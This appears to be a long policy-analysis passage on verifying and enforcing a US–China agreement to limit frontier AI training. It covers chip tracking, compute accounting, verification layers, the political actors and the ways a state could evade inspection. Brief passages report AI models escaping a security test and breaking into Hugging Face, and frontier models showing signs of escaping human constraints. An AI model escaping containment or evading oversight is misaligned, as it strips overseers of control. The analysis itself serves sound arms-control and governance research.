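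Singer proposes that the two governments start with testing for the most extreme risks. He would limit what they share, because explaining how to make a model reveal dangerous information could also help someone misuse it, a small-scale example of the transparency–security trade-off. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further than Singer or the Brookings writers. He wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. He is the only one of these American analysts to propose that both countries give something up, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote him to disagree with him.

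If Washington won't limit its own models, it could instead relax its export controls on chips in return for stricter Chinese precautions. Singer rejects any such exchange of "chips for safety", as do MacCarthy and Schonander, and McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks. Opponents argue that better chips would help China build the models that worry Washington, and that a promise of better safety practices would be hard to check. In September the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the controls were not up for negotiation. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

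The Fudan analysts, by contrast, describe chips as the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity about AI talks. But they doubt that China would give up much for access to chips on American terms. In May the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to about ten Chinese companies, at up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none when the analysts wrote. China objected to conditions such as passing the chips through the United States for testing, which it feared would allow tampering, and did not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. By November Bessent was remarking on how few chips the Chinese had ordered.

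The United States has declined to offer restraint on its own models or better access to chips, and China has offered no limit on its models, so neither is currently offering anything it would be tempted to take back. The two governments share enough interests to maintain a hotline and compare safety tests. They could come to share an interest in limiting frontier AI if both concluded that they might lose control of it.

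## Whether breaches of an AI agreement would be seen in time

If the United States and China both came to want a limit on frontier AI, each would still have to notice the other's breach early enough to respond. Under the scheme Daley describes, both governments would have to declare any training run above an agreed number of operations before it began, and let a joint body monitor it. AI laboratories and data centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify. The joint body would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if the two didn't match. The scheme would only warn each side of what the other was building, but a ceiling on training compute would need much the same evidence.

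A government could cheat in a known data centre by lying about what its chips were doing, or it could train a model on chips that the other side didn't know about.

### What outsiders can watch

Chips are the best starting point for detecting breaches, because few factories can make the advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips could also reveal roughly where they were by how quickly they answered signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key,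 and anyone who extracted the key could send the answer from somewhere else.

Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs roughly 140 megawatts. Outsiders can even estimate the size of foreign sites. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be much easier to miss because it needs only about 14 megawatts, as much as plenty of factories and ordinary data centres use.

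Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are used for, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones for customers (inference). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used to train its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If observers can misjudge an American company that sells its models to the public, they are unlikely to do better with a secret Chinese project.

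The people who carry out a training run know what the chips are doing, but a short run gives them less time to tell anyone. If 300 people knew about a forbidden run and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that somebody reported it within a year, but only a 33% chance within 48 days.

### Six layers of verification

The fullest plan for checking compliance with an AI agreement comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of checks, three based on technology and three on people.

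| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | False claims about what a chip has run | A supplier might have hidden a way in; older chips may need replacing | Open designs that both sides have examined, and chipmakers willing to use them |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The taps, and software to analyse what they record |
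| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared | An operator might write code that fools the checks | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that a member of staff knows about | A small and loyal team may keep quiet | Little, apart from protection for those who speak |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other | Some people lie well | Little |
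| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as false records | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Little; governments already do this |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these layers could verify compliance alone if governments built it fully, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a breach, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But some failures would affect several layers at once. For example, chips that nobody had fitted with a device might escape all three technical layers. Only the three layers that depend on people would then remain, and the chance of missing the breach would rise to about 13%.

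The layers also differ in how soon they could be ready. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, is one of the most important tasks for the technical layers. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. A verifier repeats a sample of the listed work on a computer that both sides trust and checks that the results match. Once the verifier has confirmed enough of the register, too little chip time remains unaccounted for to fit a forbidden run.

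If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the verifier would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. For a company with a million chips, the figure is above 99%.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a similar system in which AI companies would publish how they divide their computing power and outside auditors would check the figures. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If all of that error were hidden training, the audit would be just accurate enough for the site with 100,000 chips but far too loose for the company with a million. A government that wanted to cheat would also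 have more ways to mislead an auditor than a company.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder check that might work better. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict their connections to the outside. The chips could still answer customers' questions but would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building and the cables, but wouldn't have to see any code.

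A party breaking the agreement might split a training run across many small sites to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart think that clusters of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres much smaller than the biggest ones.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The length of a run depends on the number of operations and on how fast the chips can do them:

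time = operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Under the same assumption about the H100, 100,000 chips finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips take about 289. But as developers find better algorithms and data, they need less compute to produce a model of the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls to about a sixth each year. The table shows what would happen if that continued for two years.

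| Chips | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | Nearly 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |

Suppose an intelligence agency looks for hidden clusters once a month, and each time has a 20% chance of noticing 10,000 chips in the middle of a run. It has an 88% chance of noticing a run of today's length before it ends. As progress shortens the run, that chance falls to 30% after one year and 5% after two. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can finish arming between checks is hard to deter even with very good monitoring.

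The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined the results of many tests into one score for each model, and related it to training compute with

C = k × log F + b

where C is the model's score, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. From three families of Llama models, they put k at 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of

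e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The value of k varied widely between the families, and estimates of the yearly factor range from 1 to 50. Monitoring would get no harder if the factor were 1, but if it were 50, the 289-day run would take under six days after one year.

Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year by following the most efficient models at each date. Epoch AI says the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several times a year and "possibly even ten times or more". The higher estimates may apply to a government that only wants to reproduce what others have built, because it can copy their methods.

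An agreement might also slow this progress down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reports that some better algorithms take large training runs to develop, while others require few operations but many chips at once. Experiments with older methods also suggest that the biggest gains appear mainly in large models. A secret group with a few thousand chips would probably make slower progress than the large laboratories did while they were racing, unless it could steal their discoveries or read about them.

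The best chance of a warning may come before the training run begins. A government that wants to hide 10,000 chips has to obtain them first, and that could take much longer than training. But 10,000 is a tiny share of the supply. Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so a government could get enough if 0.5% of one supplier's output for that quarter went untracked. Many chips also belong to companies that don't train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together have less than half of the world's AI computing power.

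### Thresholds that go out of date

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to rule out the same abilities.

The threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some leading models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish said the company had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June, IT之家 reports. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about fifteen months of progress.

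A lower threshold would also cover many more models, so inspectors would have to spend more time on models that nobody was worried about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

Kaplan's disclosure started an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether agreements based on compute could still work. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for most of them. Some plans would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If that assumption were wrong, a cheat would get the algorithms without having to develop them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that Anthropic's best model had used about 3 ×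 10^26 FLOP. If so, dangerous abilities may still take more compute than a small hidden cluster can easily supply. Anthropic did not publish the figures for each model, so neither argument proves much.

Regulators can deal with the problem by lowering their thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter for models that need closer examination, and updating the threshold as technology changes. Rival governments would find this harder, because each change would need a new negotiation, and SALT II took nearly seven years. They could agree in advance to lower the threshold each year, but if the right factor to lower it by could be anything from 1 to 50, they would probably disagree about the schedule as well.

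A limit on something closer to ability might last longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Developers could stay within a limit on loss and still increase ability by doing more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would combine several tests of the finished model and give independent evaluators access to the laboratory.

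Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the INF Treaty, they could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. An agreement will therefore probably have to limit compute, even though compute is a poor guide to danger.

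### What inspectors would learn

Closer monitoring would help with many of these problems, but it could also expose a company's most valuable secrets. A rival that copied a sixfold improvement in training methods would gain about as much as it would from having six times as many chips. An inspector who reads the code for a training run to confirm that the run is what the operator declared might learn exactly how to make such an improvement.

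Commercial secrecy limits what even friendly inspectors can publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent American evaluator, a high level of access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It would surely be stricter with inspectors from China.

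Political scientists describe dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, by its distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. The harder this is, the more closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they came to check. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so limits on them are relatively practical. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is specialised enough that a government can allow close inspection without revealing much about the rest of its economy. A comparison of 24 military technologies found that governments had failed to limit almost all of those that were both hard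 to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons.

AI seems to belong with the drones and cyber weapons. A model that writes software for a bank can also look for weaknesses in a power grid, and the same data centre may serve hospitals, train new models and analyse photographs for the army. An agreement could reduce both difficulties by covering only the largest clusters of specialised chips, which most businesses don't own, although companies also keep their best models on those clusters.

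Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. For example, inspectors might agree to see only power readings and cable traffic, to protect a company's code. This would leave some doubt about what the chips were doing, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand access to the code. If the inspectors instead used AI to learn more from the same readings, they would be more likely to catch a cheat, but they might also work out how the company designs its models. Its government would then want to give them fewer readings.

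Daley's cycle describes the danger well, but it need not always happen. The inspectors at the Soviet missile factory measured one stage of each missile and learned little else, and the limit on connections between chips works in a similar way. Whether an AI agreement can avoid the cycle depends on how many such narrow measurements engineers can find.

Washington and Beijing would also start with different amounts of information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its computing power and have several outside evaluators work inside it. If other American companies did the same, Beijing could learn a lot without sending inspectors, while Washington would still need inspectors in China.

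### Reasons for optimism

Supporters of verification point out that so few companies make advanced chips that governments could track nearly all the new ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that proposals to control chips often take the control of plutonium and enriched uranium as their model. The comparison is helpful because inspectors can track nuclear material without finding every workshop that might turn it into a bomb. However, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a sixth every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Millions of chips are also already in use, and China makes some of its own, so the two governments would need a count of existing chips and access to Chinese factories too.

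Governments could also rely on the hardware to record its own use. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves samples of its memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. If someone tampers with the processor, an enclosure could destroy the chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one, because China, which already fears tampering with imported Nvidia chips, would want to examine any such processor thoroughly.

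The strongest reply is that arms control has never needed certainty of detection. The United States accepted the 1963 test ban and SALT I knowing that it might miss small violations, because these would have made little difference. An AI agreement could likewise set its limit far below the level that worries either side. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a dangerous model takes 10^27. With today's methods, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years to train one. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of six a year, every tenfold gap between the limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors about fifteen more months. However, both countries would have to give up many useful models along with the dangerous ones.

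Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for much of the missing technology. But they assume strong political will, and the history of inspection suggests that access is the hardest thing to obtain.

### Warships, missiles or germ laboratories

The largest AI data centres resemble the battleships of the 1920s in that they take many months to build and a rival can see them from outside. If an agreement only limited the construction of new data centres, the two governments could probably monitor it with satellites and ordinary intelligence.

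A limit on training inside those data centres would be more like the INF Treaty, because training and inference look alike in a rack of chips, as the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles did in their canisters. Large training runs are currently closest to mobile missiles. Governments could monitor these runs, but only with the inspected country's cooperation and equipment that engineers haven't finished building.

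Small training runs are more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which hid among civilian laboratories until a director defected. A thousand chips fit in one large room. Today they would take too long to reproduce a model that requires 10^26 operations, but if the time needed falls by a factor of six a year, they could do it in 80 days by late 2028. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20, but a government that agreed to delete a forbidden model could keep a copy on a few disks. The government would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale, which would give inspectors another chance to notice the copy.

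A limit on what the largest clusters may do has a reasonable chance of working, because a country trying to overtake the best existing models will probably continue to need a lot of chips. But an agreement to prevent anyone from obtaining an ability that AI models already have would get harder to verify each year.

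## Who would hold governments and AI companies to an agreement

Noticing a breach in time helps only if somebody can make the responsible government or company stop. Soviet leaders did not have to fear voters, so the only people at home who could object were a few ministers and generals. Frontier AI differs because private companies build the models and many Americans now have strong opinions about them.

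### What American voters want

By September 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. More than half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed the companies down.

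Graham found that a position on nuclear arms with 60 to 69% support could prevail even against powerful government departments. That finding may not apply to the 86% support here, because he counted opinions on actual arms control initiatives and these questions were about rules for American companies.

When pollsters bring up China, the results are less consistent. In one survey, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred strict rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Politico poll five months later, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

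The congressional elections of November 2026 are a better test than surveys because voters had to weigh AI against everything else. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove the votes of just 1% of people, the lowest figure on his list (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites an October poll in which 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also gives a figure of over half.

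These results are compatible because a voter can have only one top issue but many major ones. The exit polls probably overstate voters' concern, though, because asking people about data centres brings the issue to mind. Reason also mentions that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because nearly every candidate opposed data centres by then.

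Local votes were much clearer, with opponents of data centres winning 40 of 41 ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. People complained mainly about electricity bills, water and the environment.

Americans therefore know about AI, care about it and can punish politicians over it. But few have probably heard of the AI incident channel with China or the understanding on humans in military decisions. President Trump could drop either one and lose hardly any votes, much as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty. His government faces public pressure over AI in general, but little over the AI agreements it has made.

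AI companies also face lawsuits, which can hurt them without voters having to act. But courts can enforce only existing law, and Persily thinks current liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with an existential risk.

### What the new Congress could do

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would then need four Republican votes to get an AI law past a filibuster and eleven to approve a treaty, two more than Obama needed for New START. Hashim expects a law early in 2027 that makes companies submit their most powerful models for testing and approval, although Trump would have to sign it.

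A federal law limiting AI training could support an agreement with China even if it never mentioned China. Presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties on their own authority, but they can't repeal an act of Congress. American companies would still have to obey the law after a president had abandoned the agreement. The protection would be imperfect, because the president appoints the officials who enforce the law, and the companies would soon ask Congress why only they should be restricted.

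### Who decides in Beijing

Outsiders know little about how China's leaders decide AI policy. Foreign policy officials went to the Geneva talks in 2024, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade, met Bessent in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, has required companies to register their public chatbots since 2023. Xi Jinping sets the overall direction, and *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, treats his July 2026 speech at an AI conference as the basic guidance for everyone else.

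To judge whether an autocrat's colleagues could punish him, Weeks asked who controlled appointments and the security services. In China, Xi largely controls both. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, he began a third term as party leader in 2022, and outsiders can't name a colleague who could remove him. His government looks less like Brezhnev's Politburo and more like the one-man party regimes that complied with treaties less than democracies did in Chyzh's study. An AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on whether Xi continued to want it, and then on a successor he has not yet named.

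There is some evidence that China's leader might want an agreement. In November 2026 the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that AI could develop goals people didn't intend during an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI), and might even threaten human survival. The party controls the journal closely, so its leaders were evidently willing to let officials read this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI wants an international halt and so has reason to look for encouraging signs, but the statements are public and easy to check.

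However, the warning about survival takes up only one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about American export controls and poor countries' lack of access to AI. In a summary published later that month, *Qiushi* recommends that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such cooperation would be welcome, but it would not restrain the development of frontier models.

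Chinese readers also hear about the danger. In July *Qiushi*'s website ran a commentary on OpenAI models that had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that people lose control of AI, included a sceptic's reply, and blamed lax American regulation. In September a Chinese news site carried a report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

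Chinese citizens' views on this are harder to know. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, and people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster. In a *People's Daily* interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), the scholar Xue Lan discussed why some countries are more pessimistic about AI.

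Even if most Chinese people came to fear AI, they could not vote Xi out for breaking an agreement to limit frontier AI. He might worry about unrest if AI put millions of people out of work, but the protests would be about jobs rather than the agreement. China's government is about as insulated from public pressure over such an agreement as the Soviet government was over missiles.

### How an agreement would bind companies

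Private companies built American missiles during the Cold War, including Hercules, whose Utah factory had Soviet inspectors stationed at its gate under the INF Treaty. But the US government was the customer, so production of a missile ended when the government stopped ordering it. AI companies, by contrast, sell to the public and to other businesses, and decide for themselves when to train their next models.

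Fujimoto and Benz draw on a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison to argue that companies competing to be first may give too little weight to the national interest. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would directly address only the second.

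Governments already hold private companies to an arms control agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Each member must apply the ban to people and companies on its territory, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Under an AI agreement, each government would promise the other to keep training below some limit, then pass a law requiring companies to get a licence for large training runs and report how they used their chips. A regulator would check the reports and could fine a company or shut down its data centre.

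In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, proposed several of the powers that a regulator would need. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, they want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and regulators to station staff inside the companies. Companies that failed safety standards would have to scale back or pause their work.

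A law of this kind would have to cover what companies do abroad. According to analysts at Fudan University, Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories could get around export controls by using computing power in other countries. An American company could evade a training limit the same way.

### Who has leverage over whom

AI companies can spend large sums on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Anna Brockman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI committees supported lost in November. Many Republicans lost that month, so this is weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry. But committees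 that wanted tighter rules also outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry less than before.

The companies' knowledge may matter more than their money. Soviet diplomats could seldom challenge the military's technical advice, and officials negotiating over AI will likewise depend on companies to tell them what a limit would cost and whether a rival could evade it. Companies also have their own views about China. While Trump was in Beijing in May, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could narrow the American lead to a few months, and called for measures to slow them down. A company can sincerely want safety rules and still help persuade Washington that the United States is in a race with China.

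The US government has its own leverage over AI companies. It is a large customer and controls exports, and Bessent said in May that it was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release new models. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li describes a contradiction in how Washington uses this leverage. American forces reportedly used generative AI to choose targets in operations against Iran, while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

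Zhou also writes that Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss giving about 5% of their shares to a body chosen by the government. The shares might give officials more influence over the companies. But the government would also profit from the companies' growth, giving it one more reason not to limit that growth.

### What companies do voluntarily

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but in November it still delayed a training run. The two decisions are consistent if the company is willing to hold back but won't promise to while its competitors carry on. A state in the repeated game is in the same position, because its worst outcome is to be the only one holding back.

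The delay shows that a leading laboratory can stop for a while and survive, but Anthropic might not have waited if a rival had been about to overtake it. The February decision is better evidence about promises, because the company could make it without a vote in Congress or the six months' notice that SALT I required.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that heads of AI companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company that fears slowing down alone would benefit from a law that restrained every company. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, doubts that the executives mean it. Mills quotes him paraphrasing their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." Their sincerity could be tested by whether they support a bill with penalties.

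Employees may be a better check than executives, since executives need their help to carry out a forbidden training run. However, companies need fewer and fewer people for each piece of research. At Anthropic, the share of research tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who knew about the forbidden run from 300 to 50 would lower the chance that someone reports it within a year from 95% to about 40%.

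### Committees and reviews

Under the Soviet Big Five, one minister could not easily abandon a limit that the others had approved. American AI diplomacy depends much more on one person. The Fudan analysts explain that Bessent became the main American voice on AI partly because David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, moved to an advisory council in March. One powerful official can reach a deal quickly, but when he leaves, nobody else in the government may have a stake in it.

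An American equivalent of the Big Five would need at least the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and whoever tests the AI models. A new president could still overrule a limit that all of them had approved and planned around, but only against their advice. China would need a similar group under Xi that included its security services and technology ministries. A serious weakness of such a group is that its own members may help to break the agreement. Ustinov, the first chairman of the Big Five, helped to choose the illegal site for the Krasnoyarsk radar, so at least one member should have no interest in building what the agreement limits.

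The yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement are an obvious model for regular reviews. They worked partly because the admirals who attended could order captains to change their behavior. A Treasury official can't give orders to engineers at OpenAI, so an AI review would need either regulators with legal power over the companies or senior people from the companies. The company people would be nervous about discussing their methods in front of Chinese competitors.

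### Scientists' dialogues

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together leading Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

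Experts from both countries have agreed on what to forbid, but their governments have not. There is no public sign that either government has made the red lines binding. If Anthropic's figures are a guide, companies are getting closer to the red line on self-improvement, although people still supervise the work.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019 (CISS 2026). The talks continued while the official dialogue lapsed. CISS says that US–China expert discussions cover loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, as well as what each side means by its terms. Agreeing on definitions is useful because the two governments couldn't agree on whether they were discussing "AI" or "super intelligence".

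The Pugwash scientists also had access to their leaders, but Sakharov still couldn't persuade Khrushchev not to resume nuclear testing in 1961. Some of today's researchers have more direct power than he did. Pachocki and Clark hold senior positions at companies that decide which models to train, so they could apply some of their proposals without waiting for a government. But they would be acting alone, and Anthropic stopped promising to do that in February.

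### Whether public pressure would help

The case for public pressure is strongest before an agreement exists, because the officials and companies that could make one last can't do much until then. Washington has so far offered no limit on its own models, and Trump opposes slowing down. American officials had other priorities in the 1950s too, and in Knopf's account protest forced them to consider a test ban. Penniman wants to use the current mood to "go big", with a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies can release them.

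The opposing view is that public pressure would push leaders towards rivalry or empty gestures. Many voters who fear AI also fear losing to China, and a politician can answer both fears by promising safe American models that stay ahead. Empty gestures are also a real danger, because very few voters could tell whether an audit of training compute was strict enough to work. About eight in ten Americans want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and Trump can tell them that he and Xi have already agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

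Anger about data centres could also weaken the American bargaining position. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If local voters limited American computing power without an agreement, China would have less reason to offer anything in exchange for a limit. But an American government that no longer expected to win the race might be more interested in a deal.

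An agreement that limits frontier AI probably needs public pressure in the United States to begin, because nobody with power there is asking for one that binds both countries. That pressure is less likely to keep the agreement in force than to start it. After the 1963 test ban moved explosions underground, most people stopped thinking about them, and testing continued for decades. If Congress protected households from higher electricity bills, many voters might lose interest in AI in the same way, while companies went on training larger models in places where nobody minded the data centres.
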